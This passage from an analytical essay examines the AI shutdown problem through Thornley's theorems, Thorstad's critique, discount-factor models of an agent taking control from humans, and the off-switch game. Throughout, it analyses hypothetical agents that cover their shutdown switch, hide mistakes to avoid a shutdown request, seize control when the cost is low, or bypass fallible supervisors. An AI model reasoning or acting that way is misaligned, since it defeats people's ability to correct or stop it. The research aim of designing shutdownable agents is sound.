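No action gives the robot this hybrid, but Prevent gives it the same odds of matching trajectories, so the robot is indifferent between Prevent and the hybrid.

Suppose the robot prefers U after Prevent to P after Prevent. It is indifferent between U after Leave and U after Prevent, and between P after Prevent and P after Leave. By Transitivity, it prefers U after Leave to P after Leave. So a preference about the press that holds after one action holds after all of them.

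Better Chances then implies that the robot prefers a 0.9 chance of U after Leave to a 0.5 chance of it, where the alternative in both cases is P after Leave. So it prefers the hybrid to what Leave gives. Since it is indifferent between the hybrid and what Prevent gives, Transitivity implies that it prefers what Prevent gives to what Leave gives. A parallel argument shows that it prefers what Leave gives to what Cause gives.

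By Backward Induction, the robot treats its three actions as these lotteries, so it prefers Prevent to the other two. By the link between preference and choice, it reliably chooses Prevent. A robot that prefers P to U reliably chooses Cause, by the same steps with the roles swapped.

The proof relies on Option Set Independence throughout because it compares lotteries that the robot can't choose in the hall, such as the hybrid or U for certain. If the robot's rankings could change with the available options, we couldn't use those comparisons to predict what it does in the hall.

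### Agents without a utility function, and agents without a preference

The 2015 theorems assumed that the agent maximises a utility function, but the First Theorem applies to a wider class of agents. Thornley doesn't assume Completeness or Continuity, and he replaces Independence with weaker conditions.

For example, suppose a robot judges deliveries by speed and by the warmth of the coffee. It prefers one lottery to another only if the first does at least as well on average by both standards and better by one. It has a preferential gap between a fast, lukewarm delivery and a slow, hot one, so it is not an expected utility maximiser, but it can still meet all six conditions. If being stopped in the hall scores worse than carrying on by both standards, the robot will cover the switch. Thornley also describes the 2015 results as about incentives to manipulate the button, whereas his own conditions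 specify when an agent will act on those incentives.

If the agent has no preference about the press, we can't tell from the theorem what it will do. Better Chances also covers this case, so an agent that meets the six conditions and has no preference between U and P has no preference among Prevent, Leave and Cause either. Thornley's 2025 paper defines lacking a preference between two options as choosing between them at random. By this definition, the robot would sometimes cover the switch rather than choose Leave, since it would lose nothing by doing so. The hope is that it wouldn't cover the switch if it had to give up even a little.

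Outside this simple setting, an agent might have other reasons to manipulate the button. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes an agent that accepts no overall shift in probability between two groups of outcomes, but still manipulates the button because doing so improves the mix of outcomes within one group. The 2015 agent had a similar reason to want the mechanical arm that pressed the button after tails. An agent with no preference about the press might also be useless for other reasons, which Thornley's Second Theorem addresses.

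### Breaking the conditions one at a time

An agent that prefers to keep running will reliably leave the shutdown button alone only if it violates one of the six conditions. But some violations would make the agent useless, and others wouldn't change what it does with the button.

Thornley thinks people could perhaps train useful agents that violate Transitivity or Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, but he doesn't see how this would help. The proof supports him. It uses Transitivity only for comparisons that involve being stopped, so a robot with circular preferences among three corridors violates Transitivity and may still cover the switch. To help, the violation would have to occur in those comparisons. For instance, the robot might prefer U to P after Prevent but not after Leave, despite being indifferent between the matching lotteries. The proof needs only the simplest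 case of the fourth condition, in which one trajectory replaces another that the agent ranks equally, and it is hard to think of a reason for an agent to object to that.

Thornley rejects the idea of breaking Backward Induction because an agent that didn't think even one step ahead would be of little use. But an agent could instead settle on a whole plan at the start and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. In his 2025 paper, Thornley uses resolute choice to protect agents with incomplete preferences from trades that would leave them worse off. It wouldn't protect the shutdown button, though, because a resolute robot that prefers to keep running would plan to cover it.

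He calls Better Chances a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty. A robot that ignored it in every situation might take the corridor where it usually spills the coffee. We can imagine a narrower exception, where the robot responds to chances except when they concern whether someone will stop it. Such a robot might be both useful and safe around the shutdown button, but it would be difficult to train in that exception without creating a wider one.

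Armstrong's correction to the utility function violates Option Set Independence because adding an option can change how the robot ranks the existing ones. Suppose that the robot can shut down or deliver instant coffee. The correction makes shutting down worth as much as delivering instant coffee, so the robot is indifferent. If the robot can also deliver fresh coffee, which it prefers to instant, the correction makes shutting down worth as much as delivering fresh coffee. The robot then prefers shutting down to delivering instant coffee. Thornley sees some promise in this approach because the robot remains indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative, but he also points to the failures that Soares and colleagues found in corrections of this kind.

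The most natural candidate is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, since people could try to train the agent to dislike tampering. But the dislike must be strong enough to outweigh what the agent gains by tampering. If a delivery is worth 1 to the robot and its dislike of tampering subtracts k, then Prevent is worth 0.9 − k and Leave is worth 0.5, so the robot covers the switch unless k is more than 0.4. If the delivery were worth 10, k would have to be more than 4. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident that the trained aversion is strong enough, or that it covers every method of tampering the agent might discover.

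### An agent that someone has asked to stop

Thorstad doesn't contest the other five conditions, though he notes that economists and philosophers have challenged several of them. He argues that the First Theorem describes only an agent's unconditional preferences, not its preferences after a person asks it to stop, because in Thornley's setting nobody has yet asked the agent for anything. He illustrates the difference with his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog has an unconditional preference for eating the thing, but conditional on being told to drop it, the dog prefers not to eat it.

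He therefore adds an earlier step, at which a person may ask the agent to shut down. This can change the agent's beliefs. It will think a press more likely, but it may also take the request as a sign that carrying on is dangerous. Suppose that carrying on is worth 10 to an agent unless it leads to a disaster, which is worth −1,000, and that shutting down is worth 0. If the agent thinks the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, carrying on is worth

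(0.999 × 10) − (0.001 × 1,000) = 8.99.

If a worried request raises that chance to 2 percent, the value becomes

(0.98 × 10) − (0.02 × 1,000) = −10.2.

The agent prefers to shut down, so the First Theorem now implies that it will choose Cause. Thornley counts this as a failure too, but Thorstad's definition of the problem allows it, and it is hard to see the harm in an agent pressing its own button after someone has asked it to stop.

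A request to stop also turns covering the switch into an act of defiance. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes won't be indifferent between two trajectories that differ only in whether it defied a request, so it violates the third condition and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Thorstad asks whether it is difficult to build a competent agent that will stop when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. He concludes that the theorem can't establish this difficulty without the further assumption that agents would be badly confused about what people want, or largely unconcerned with it, even when people tell them emphatically. This seems right as a point about what the theorem proves, because none of the six conditions specifies how an agent will respond to a request.

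The best reply is that Thorstad assumes part of the alignment that the shutdown button was meant to work without. The request changed the agent's decision in the example above only because the disaster was bad by the agent's own standards. In his 2025 paper, Thornley considers an agent that wants only to make more paperclips. A request to stop is evidence that people are alarmed, but that gives this agent no reason to expect fewer paperclips if it carries on. The request also gives it an extra reason to resist, because it makes a press more likely. If the request raises the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.95, and the agent can still reduce it to 0.1 by choosing Prevent, then Prevent improves its chance of carrying on by 0.85 instead of 0.4.

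For the other point, Thorstad explicitly assumes that the agent respects people. But Thornley introduced the button because making agents do what people want has proved difficult. The 2025 paper treats full alignment as a first line of defence and a trained aversion to resisting shutdown as a second, and looks for a third that would work if both failed. A safeguard for that situation can't depend on the agent's respect for people. Thornley wasn't answering Thorstad, whose paper dates from June 2026 and appears to have no published response yet.

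Thorstad anticipates some of this, arguing that an agent that doesn't always do what people want is very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, which is often disobedient but isn't going to eat him. There is indeed a lot of room between perfect alignment and total unconcern, and an agent somewhere in the middle might well stop when asked, depending on how much it stands to gain by continuing. If defying a request counts as a loss of 2 for the agent with the 0.85 improvement, it will stop when continuing is worth 1 more than shutting down, but not when continuing is worth 10 more. So the disagreement is largely about how much regard for people training will produce, and whether that regard will hold up when the stakes are high.

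Thorstad's argument is weaker when applied to what an agent does before anyone asks it to shut down. A dog that always drops things on command may still learn to eat them behind the sofa. Similarly, an agent that would obey any shutdown request might hide its mistakes so that nobody requests a shutdown. Thorstad's own definition of the problem forbids agents from trying to prevent shutdown requests. At that stage, the agent has received no warning to learn from and no request to defy. A more general respect for people might still keep it from hiding its mistakes, but the dog's obedience is not evidence of such respect.

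## Why useful agents tend to have such preferences, and what patience adds

The First Theorem would matter little if useful agents rarely cared whether anyone pressed their shutdown button. Thornley's Second Theorem gives a reason to think they often will care, and his Third Theorem concerns what they would give up to cause or prevent the button press. Unlike the First Theorem, both assume Completeness.

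### An agent that can rank its work has few ties

Suppose an agent has no preference between two lotteries, X and Y. If it satisfies Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, the Second Theorem implies that any lottery it ranks above one of them also ranks above the other, and any lottery it ranks below one also ranks below the other.

Completeness rules out a preferential gap, so the agent must be indifferent between X and Y, meaning that it weakly prefers each to the other. If it strictly prefers a lottery X+ to X, then it weakly prefers X+ to X, and X to Y, so by Transitivity it weakly prefers X+ to Y. If it also weakly preferred Y to X+, then by Transitivity it would weakly prefer X to X+, which contradicts its strict preference for X+ over X. So it strictly prefers X+ to Y. The proofs of the other parts work the same way.

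In the online discussion of Thornley's paper, one reader called this a well-known fact about complete and transitive preferences. The new part is its application to trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley imagines an agent trained to discover facts. It should prefer more facts to fewer, at least between trajectories that end at the same time, or nobody could rely on it to do its job. Suppose there are six short trajectories, one for each number of facts discovered from 0 to 5, and six long ones with the same range. That gives 36 pairs of a short trajectory and a long one.

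Say the agent is indifferent between discovering 3 facts in a short trajectory and 3 in a long one. It prefers a long trajectory with 4 facts to a long one with 3, so by the theorem it also prefers the long trajectory with 4 facts to the short one with 3. Similarly, it prefers the short trajectory with 3 facts to a long one with 2. Each short trajectory can therefore tie with at most one long trajectory, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs and must have one in at least 30.

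An agent that cares only about the number of facts has six ties, the maximum. If it also valued a longer run, but by less than one fact, it would have no ties.

Thornley calls this example "unduly precise", since a useful agent needn't distinguish every number of facts. We can relax it by supposing that the agent sorts the six trajectories of each length into equal-sized grades and doesn't care which trajectory it gets within a grade:

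| Grades the agent distinguishes at each length | Most pairs in which it can lack a preference |
|---|---|
| 6 | 6 of 36 |
| 3 | 12 of 36 |
| 2 | 18 of 36 |
| 1 | 36 of 36 |

An agent that gives every outcome the same grade might not care about the button, but it wouldn't care about discovering facts either. Thornley describes this trade-off between discrimination and shutdownability. By contrast, an agent that distinguishes 100 amounts at each of two lengths can have at most 100 ties among the 10,000 pairs across those lengths, or 1 percent.

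### From a count of pairs to "often"

Thornley infers that agents able to make the distinctions their work requires will often interfere with their shutdown buttons. The count alone doesn't establish this, because an agent may face some of the 36 comparisons constantly and others never. The inference also requires that the agent can often influence the button when it has a preference between what it expects after a press and what it expects otherwise.

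This premise can fail. A fact-finder that cannot influence its button may have all 30 preferences and never act on them. The premise can also fail if people press the button only when the work is finished and the agent expects to discover nothing more. If the agent cares only about facts, every comparison it then faces is one of the six ties.

For most working agents, though, the part of the premise about preferences seems plausible. Discovered facts stay discovered, so an agent that has found 3 facts compares stopping at 3 with continuing and ending with 3, 4 or 5. Given the Better Chances condition from the First Theorem, it prefers to continue if there is even a 1 percent chance of a fourth fact, and is indifferent only if it is sure it will find nothing more. People presumably wouldn't keep a fact-finder running without some such chance. It is harder to say how often agents will be able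 to influence their shutdown buttons, because that depends on what the agents can do and where people deploy them, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Earlier work on power-seeking has a similar gap. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and colleagues proved that under certain conditions most reward functions, which score the states an agent can reach, favour keeping options open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) applies one of these results to an agent that can enter the left room, enter the right room, or shut down. For most ways of rearranging the rewards, entering either room is at least as likely to be the best action as shutting down. This result describes a large collection of reward functions, but we would still need to know which one a particular agent has. Turner and colleagues wrote that their results don't mathematically prove that superintelligent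 agents will seek power, and they only conjectured that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramár tried to get closer to estimating how likely a trained agent is to avoid shutdown. They considered an agent in a situation unlike any it saw in training, and assumed that it was equally likely to have learned any goal compatible with its training. Some of these goals make shutting down the best action. If the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, the result is a goal for which shutting down is no longer best, provided the agent is patient enough. If there are ten such states, each goal that favours shutdown has ten counterparts that don't.

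Thorstad objects to the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who first comes across an unattended albino snake is less likely to steal it than to walk away, because they have already learned not to steal. Training also generalizes to unfamiliar cases, though imperfectly. The same caution applies to Thornley's 36 pairs, since the Second Theorem doesn't imply that they are equally common.

### Giving something up to control the button

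The First Theorem assumes that the agent gives up nothing by manipulating the button. In practice, manipulating the button takes time that the agent could spend on its work. Thornley calls this a resource-preserving reason to leave the button alone, and he uses the Third Theorem to argue that we can't rely on such reasons.

The theorem assigns each time step a utility, which measures how well the agent achieves its goals at that step. We can then write a trajectory as a list, such as ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ for the fact-finder, which means that it discovers six facts at the first step and two at the second, then shuts down at the third because someone has pressed the button. The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Completeness and Pareto Indifference. Pareto Indifference requires the agent to be indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same utility at every step and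 the same time of shutdown, so the list contains everything the agent cares about.

A patient agent accepts less now for more later. To define this, Thornley compares three trajectories, which I'll label here by what the agent does with its earlier utility:

Save: ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩

Keep: ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩

Spend: ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩

The letters a, b and c stand for stretches that are identical in all three trajectories, and any of them can be empty. In Keep, the agent gets utility i at one step and j at a later one. In Save, it gives up a positive amount e at the earlier step and gains k times as much at the later one. In Spend, it gains e at the earlier step and loses l times as much at the later one.

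An agent satisfies Patience for a particular choice of these values if it prefers Save to Keep and Keep to Spend. For example, if i and j are both 10, e is 1, and k and l are both 2, the agent satisfies Patience if it prefers ⟨9, 12⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩ and ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨11, 8⟩. An agent satisfies Minimal Patience if it satisfies Patience for at least one choice of values.

This is a very weak requirement. Thornley points out that an agent without even minimal patience would ignore everything after the next step. A new step begins each time the agent acts, so he expects that such an agent would seem to us to be "flailing wildly".

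Now suppose that someone might press the button before the later step, so that the agent gets ⟨10, shutdown⟩ instead of ⟨10, 10⟩. By Completeness, there are three cases:

1. The agent prefers ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩. It also prefers ⟨9, 12⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩, so by Transitivity it prefers ⟨9, 12⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩. It is willing to give up 1 at the earlier step in a trajectory where nobody shuts it down.
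2. The agent prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩. It also prefers ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨11, 8⟩, so it prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨11, 8⟩. It is willing to give up 1 at the earlier step in order to be shut down.
3. The agent is indifferent between ⟨10, 10⟩ and ⟨10, shutdown⟩. It then prefers ⟨9, 12⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩ and ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨11, 8⟩, so it is willing to make either sacrifice.

The general proof is the same, with letters in place of numbers. For every choice of values that satisfies Patience, the agent prefers Save to ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩, prefers ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩ to Spend, or both. An agent with a preferential gap between carrying on and shutting down fits none of the three cases, so the theorem needs Completeness.

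In the first case, the agent gives up 1 and gets 12 later instead of the 10 it would have had anyway. The theorem doesn't guarantee that it would give up anything for the original 10. An agent that added up its utilities and counted shutdown as zero would give up nearly all of its first 10, but the theorem doesn't assume that agents add up utilities.

Another objection is that the theorem adds nothing to informal reasoning. The reader who called the Second Theorem well known argued that if you are ever willing to spend something early for a later gain, and you stand to gain or lose by being switched off, then you will obviously spend something to influence whether that happens. Thornley replied that spelling out the conditions helps in the search for solutions, and that thinking about these two theorems first led him to consider incomplete preferences. This seems a fair defence. The informal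 argument is persuasive, but it is easy to accept without noticing how much it depends on Completeness.

### Fifty facts to prevent a shutdown

Thornley's main example has larger numbers. Suppose the fact-finder prefers 101 facts at the second step to 50 facts at the first, whatever happens afterwards. In particular, it prefers

⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩.

He adds an assumption that is not among the theorem's conditions. The agent doesn't care about an extra step in which it discovers nothing before shutting down, so it is indifferent between

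⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩.

By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It will give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown at the second, because it can then discover 101.

Without the extra assumption, the agent in the example could have the opposite preference. An agent that valued an early shutdown as much as 200 facts would prefer ⟨50, shutdown⟩ and might sacrifice facts to get somebody to press the button. But the extra assumption seems natural for an agent that cares only about facts.

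The example doesn't require much patience. A common way to model impatience is with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A fact at the next step counts for γ times as much as a fact now, a fact two steps away counts for γ² times as much, and so on. The agent prefers 101 facts at the next step to 50 now if 101γ is greater than 50, which means γ must exceed about 0.495, so even an agent that values the next step's facts half as much as this step's would give up the 50.

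We can also calculate the most that such an agent would give up now to make sure that it discovers 101 facts at some later step, when the alternative is being shut down before then:

| Discount factor | Facts it would give up if the 101 come at the next step | Facts it would give up if the 101 come 50 steps from now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1 | almost none |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | almost none |
| 0.9 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
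| 0.99 | 100.0 | 61.1 |
| 0.999 | 100.9 | 96.1 |

Patience trades off against shutdownability because a more patient agent is willing to give up more now to influence the shutdown button. In the notation of the Third Theorem, k is the later gain an agent requires for each unit it gives up, and a more patient agent accepts a smaller k. If the later gain is fixed at 12, an agent that requires a k of 3 will give up 4 units, while an agent that accepts 1.5 will give up 8. Patience matters most when the benefit is far away.

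Patience may also affect whether the agent wants to avoid shutdown at all. Krakovna and Kramár found that as the discount factor rises, a larger share of the goals compatible with training leads to avoiding shutdown, though this result depends on the assumptions that Thorstad disputes.

People want patient agents because most valuable work pays off late. A research assistant has to read before it can discover anything, and a builder has to dig foundations first. Thornley claims only that less patient agents are generally less useful. An agent that sorts incoming mail might be an exception, since it might not need to look far ahead.

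### Making agents impatient on purpose

If patience is part of the problem, developers could try to train agents to be impatient, for example by giving them more reward for facts they discover early. Thornley considers this promising but notes that any level of patience involves some loss of either shutdownability or usefulness.

A simple model makes the costs easier to see. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, describes an agent that gets a reward r at each step while it is running. People shut it down with probability p at each step, unless it takes control from them. Taking control always works, uses up the current step, and costs a further amount C. After that nobody can shut the agent down. The two options are worth:

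Staying under human control: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Taking control: γr / (1 − γ) − C

Saklakov's example has a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step. With r equal to 1, staying under human control is worth about 50 and taking control is worth 99 − C. His formulas give these results for other discount factors:

| Discount factor | Staying under human control | Taking control, before subtracting C | The agent takes control if C is below |
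|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 9 | no positive cost |
| 0.95 | 16.81 | 19 | 2.19 |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.999 | 90.99 | 999 | 908.01 |

So impatience does make an agent somewhat safer. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 wouldn't take control even if C were zero, because the reward it would lose in the current step outweighs the discounted later benefits. When C is zero, the critical discount factor is 1/(1 + √p), or about 0.91 here.

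This threshold falls as people use the button more. If the chance of a shutdown rises from 1 to 25 percent per step, the critical discount factor falls from 0.91 to 0.67. The agent with a discount factor of 0.9 may then take control if C is small enough. People are likely to use the button more when an agent's behaviour worries them, so they may lose this kind of safety when they most need it.

Impatience can make an agent much less useful. Suppose an agent acts once a second and has a discount factor of 0.9. A reward 30 seconds away is worth about 4 percent of an immediate one, so the agent would neglect most tasks that take an hour. Supervisors could reward useful preparation along the way, which would help with familiar work. But they would have to know which preparation was useful, and the agent would have little reason to look for long plans they hadn't thought of.

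At discount factors that allow more useful work, safety depends on C. The agent with a discount factor of 0.95 won't take control if it has to give up the equivalent of three steps of work, but it will if it finds a way to give up only two. Better hacking or persuasion skills, or an administrator's password, could make that possible without any change in its preferences or patience. Thornley therefore thinks the key question is whether people can ensure that manipulation always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

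They can make the agent give up more to take control, for instance by keeping the button on a separate system. A real takeover might also fail, so Saklakov's assumption of certain success makes taking control look more attractive than it would be. But the agent would have to give up a lot under every method it might discover, and more capable agents will probably find methods that require less. Impatience also does least to prevent interference when the button is about to be pressed. Even with a discount factor of 0.1, the fact-finder would give up 10 facts now to discover 101 at the next step.

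An agent trained to be averse to tampering may still weigh that aversion against what it would gain, and a sufficiently patient agent may tamper anyway. Thornley adds that patient agents may put a lot of resources into searching for methods that their training didn't cover, such as building a decoy button.

### "Show" or "suggest"

The online summary listed with Thornley's preprint states that the theorems "show" that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to manipulate the shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. The preprint itself and the published paper use the weaker word "suggest", which is as much as the proofs support.

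The three theorems have no premise about how often agents face the relevant choices. An agent could meet every condition in all three and never touch its button, because nobody puts it in a position to do so. "Will often try" is therefore a prediction, based partly on assumptions about deployment that the theorems don't include.

The theorems also don't combine into a single proof about manipulation that requires a sacrifice. The First Theorem shows how a preference leads to an action, but only where manipulating the button has no effect on anything else the agent cares about. The Third Theorem covers cases where manipulation means giving something up, but it only establishes which trajectories the agent prefers. An agent's preference between ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩ determines what it does if it can choose either one and is certain to get it. If the manipulation might fail,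 we need further conditions on how the agent deals with risk.

The online summary also states the patience trade-off without qualification, and that claim is easier to defend. For a fixed later gain, a more patient agent is willing to give up more now, which is nearly what "more patient" means here. Whether it interferes with the button still depends on how much it would have to give up to do so.

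The theorems are still a useful guide to design. A designer who wants to be sure that an agent will leave its button alone can't rely on the agent rarely having an opportunity to interfere with it, so they have to break one of the theorems' conditions. The options under the Second and Third Theorems are not obviously better than those under the First. An agent that makes fewer distinctions or looks less far ahead is less useful. An aversion to tampering breaks Pareto Indifference if the utilities don't include the aversion, but the agent might still overcome the aversion.

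Option Set Independence is a harder case. Thornley claims that Armstrong's correction breaks this condition, but a reader disputed this in the online discussion, pointing out that the corrected agent acts just like an ordinary maximiser until the button is pressed. Thornley and the reader seem to be talking about different comparisons. The agent's ranking of shutdown does vary with the options, as Thornley says, but its ranking of its earlier actions need not vary. That helps explain why the correction didn't stop the 2015 agent from building an arm to press its own button.

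After what he called a cursory look, Thornley therefore concluded that no condition was clearly both feasible and helpful to break in a useful agent. He had already begun to explore one of them, completeness, further. Both the Second and the Third Theorem depend on completeness, so an agent with the right preferential gaps could escape both.

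## Guarantees from an agent's uncertainty about what people want

The agents in Thornley's theorems are certain of their own goals. Other researchers give an agent the goal of serving a particular person but leave it unsure what that person wants. If the person tries to switch the agent off, the agent can take this as a sign that its plan is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a theorem based on this idea, and Thorstad counts it among the formal results that people use to argue that shutdown isn't so difficult.

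### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action that affects a person, and it moves first. It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling its off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can defer, which means telling the person its plan and waiting for the person to allow the action or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for it, but the robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the person.

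The theorem assumes that the person is rational, which here means allowing the action whenever U is at least 0 and switching the robot off otherwise. The robot's options are then worth:

Acting: E[U]

Switching itself off: 0

Deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. The same is true of their averages, so the robot never does better by acting at once or switching itself off than by deferring. If it thinks that U might be positive and might be negative, deferring is strictly better than both.

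Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts without deferring, the expected value is (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 5) = 4. If it defers, the person allows the action only when it is worth 10, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The difference of 2 is the expected harm that the person prevents.

The robot benefits from leaving the switch exposed because the person has a reason for using it. If lightning shut the robot down 40 percent of the time, regardless of U, leaving the switch exposed would be worth only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the robot would do better to protect it.

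This does not conflict with Thornley's First Theorem, which assumes that tampering changes only the chance of a press. A deferring robot does prefer that the person leave the switch alone, because it then expects 10 rather than 0. But tampering would also lower the value it expects when there is no press, from 10 to 4. If the switch works, the robot is left on only when the action is good, whereas a robot that has disabled its switch is left on whether the action is good or bad.

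### Learning what the person wants

The off-switch game is a small case of a framework that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues set out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants from what they do. A robot can learn this way that people want coffee, but it should not come to want coffee for itself. In the cooperative version, the robot's aim is always to do well by the person's reward function, which only the person knows. Both receive the same reward at every step. The paper proves that the two can do as well as possible even if the robot bases its choices only on the current situation and its current beliefs about the reward.

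The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw two staples might infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If making one of each leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50, the person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

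Using an off switch also sends a message that the robot has to interpret correctly. The best pair of strategies assumes that the person and the robot can coordinate perfectly beforehand, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot couldn't count on this.

### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. Letting the toddler switch the car off would be reckless, because the car's estimate of what it should do is already roughly right and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

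In the worked example, suppose that the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 6 − 8e.

This is more than 4 only if e is below 0.25. A robot that estimates a higher error rate will bypass the person.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended this kind of calculation to any beliefs the robot might have and let the error rate differ between good and bad actions. If the person's only mistakes are blocking good actions, deferring is worth 6 − 6e, and the robot stops deferring once e exceeds one third. If the person's only mistakes are approving bad actions, deferring is worth 6 − 2e, which never falls below 4. The robot may therefore have a reason to bypass someone who is too cautious, but not someone who approves everything. This is a problem because people usually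 want a worried supervisor to err on the side of stopping the machine.

The robot also tolerates fewer mistakes as it becomes more confident. Keeping the values of 10 and −5 gives:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Robot stops deferring if the error rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 9 | 5.3% |
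| 0.99 | 9.85 | 9.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 9.985 | 9.99 | 0.05% |

The gap between the two middle columns is the most the robot would give up to ask. At a confidence of 0.99, this gap is only 0.05, so a short delay could make the robot act without asking. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results hold only if the person's feedback is free.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a related result for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is

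σ²r − |μ|c,

where c is the chance that the person overrides the robot's best guess, and r measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises. The second term is what the robot would lose if the overrides came at random, like lightning.

In their simulations, the robot was most valuable to people when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it less certain than that to get more deference reduced its value, especially when it had more actions to choose from. They concluded that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

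Even if the person never errs, the robot may misunderstand the answer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and deferring to Alice has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If Rob has a chance m of mishearing "yes" as "no" or the reverse, the value of deferring falls to 40.5 − 41m. Rob then books without asking when m is above about 1.2 percent.

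None of this refutes the theorem, which explicitly assumes that the person decides correctly and the robot knows it. But it narrows the guarantee a lot, because a confident robot will defer only to people who are almost never wrong. Defenders can reply that a helpful robot should behave this way. Clark cites a 2017 result by Smitha Milli and colleagues, who found that a robot can serve imperfectly rational people better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their instructions. I find this convincing for the toddler, but the robot would still have to decide which other people's judgment is that unreliable. A trained system would need an accurate idea of its supervisors' reliability and its own.

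### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

The person in the original game knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, asked what happens if each side has some private information. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows which version the deletion code suits, and the person doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

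| | Code suits version 1.0 | Code suits version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The average payoff across the four combinations is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs the code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for version 2.0. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The person is perfectly rational and the assistant's only goal is to help, but in the best arrangement the assistant still runs the code without asking half the time.

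Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer without loss if it observes nothing relevant that the person doesn't already know. If the person's observations add nothing to the assistant's, the assistant never needs to defer. They also found that, between these extremes, giving the person more information can unexpectedly make the assistant defer less, as can giving the assistant less information.

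Communication helps if there is enough of it. In the example, the assistant could tell the person which version the code suits. The person could then make every decision correctly, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. But the person could equally well tell the assistant which version the computer runs and let the assistant decide alone. More limited communication can also reduce deference.

These results limit the guarantee to cases where people know at least as much as the agent about the decision, or can find out. This excludes many of the cases that worry people most, in which an agent has more sensors and thinks faster than its supervisors. To be covered, a trained system would have to tell its supervisors everything relevant it knows, in a form they could understand. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds its guarantee on this game.

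### Agents that would rather not learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare deferring to gathering free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser never expects to do worse by learning something before it decides, if the information is free and the agent is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth argues that AI agents might not meet these conditions. Agents that follow some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and they sometimes avoid evidence because it might mislead them. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, and a sophisticated agent would probably assign some chance to its own updating going wrong. However small that chance is, the agent does best to refuse free information in some situation.

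This objection doesn't seem to affect the original theorem. If the person never errs, deferring gives the robot max(U, 0), which is at least as good as each alternative whatever U turns out to be. The robot therefore doesn't have to maximise expected utility or update any beliefs to have a reason to defer.

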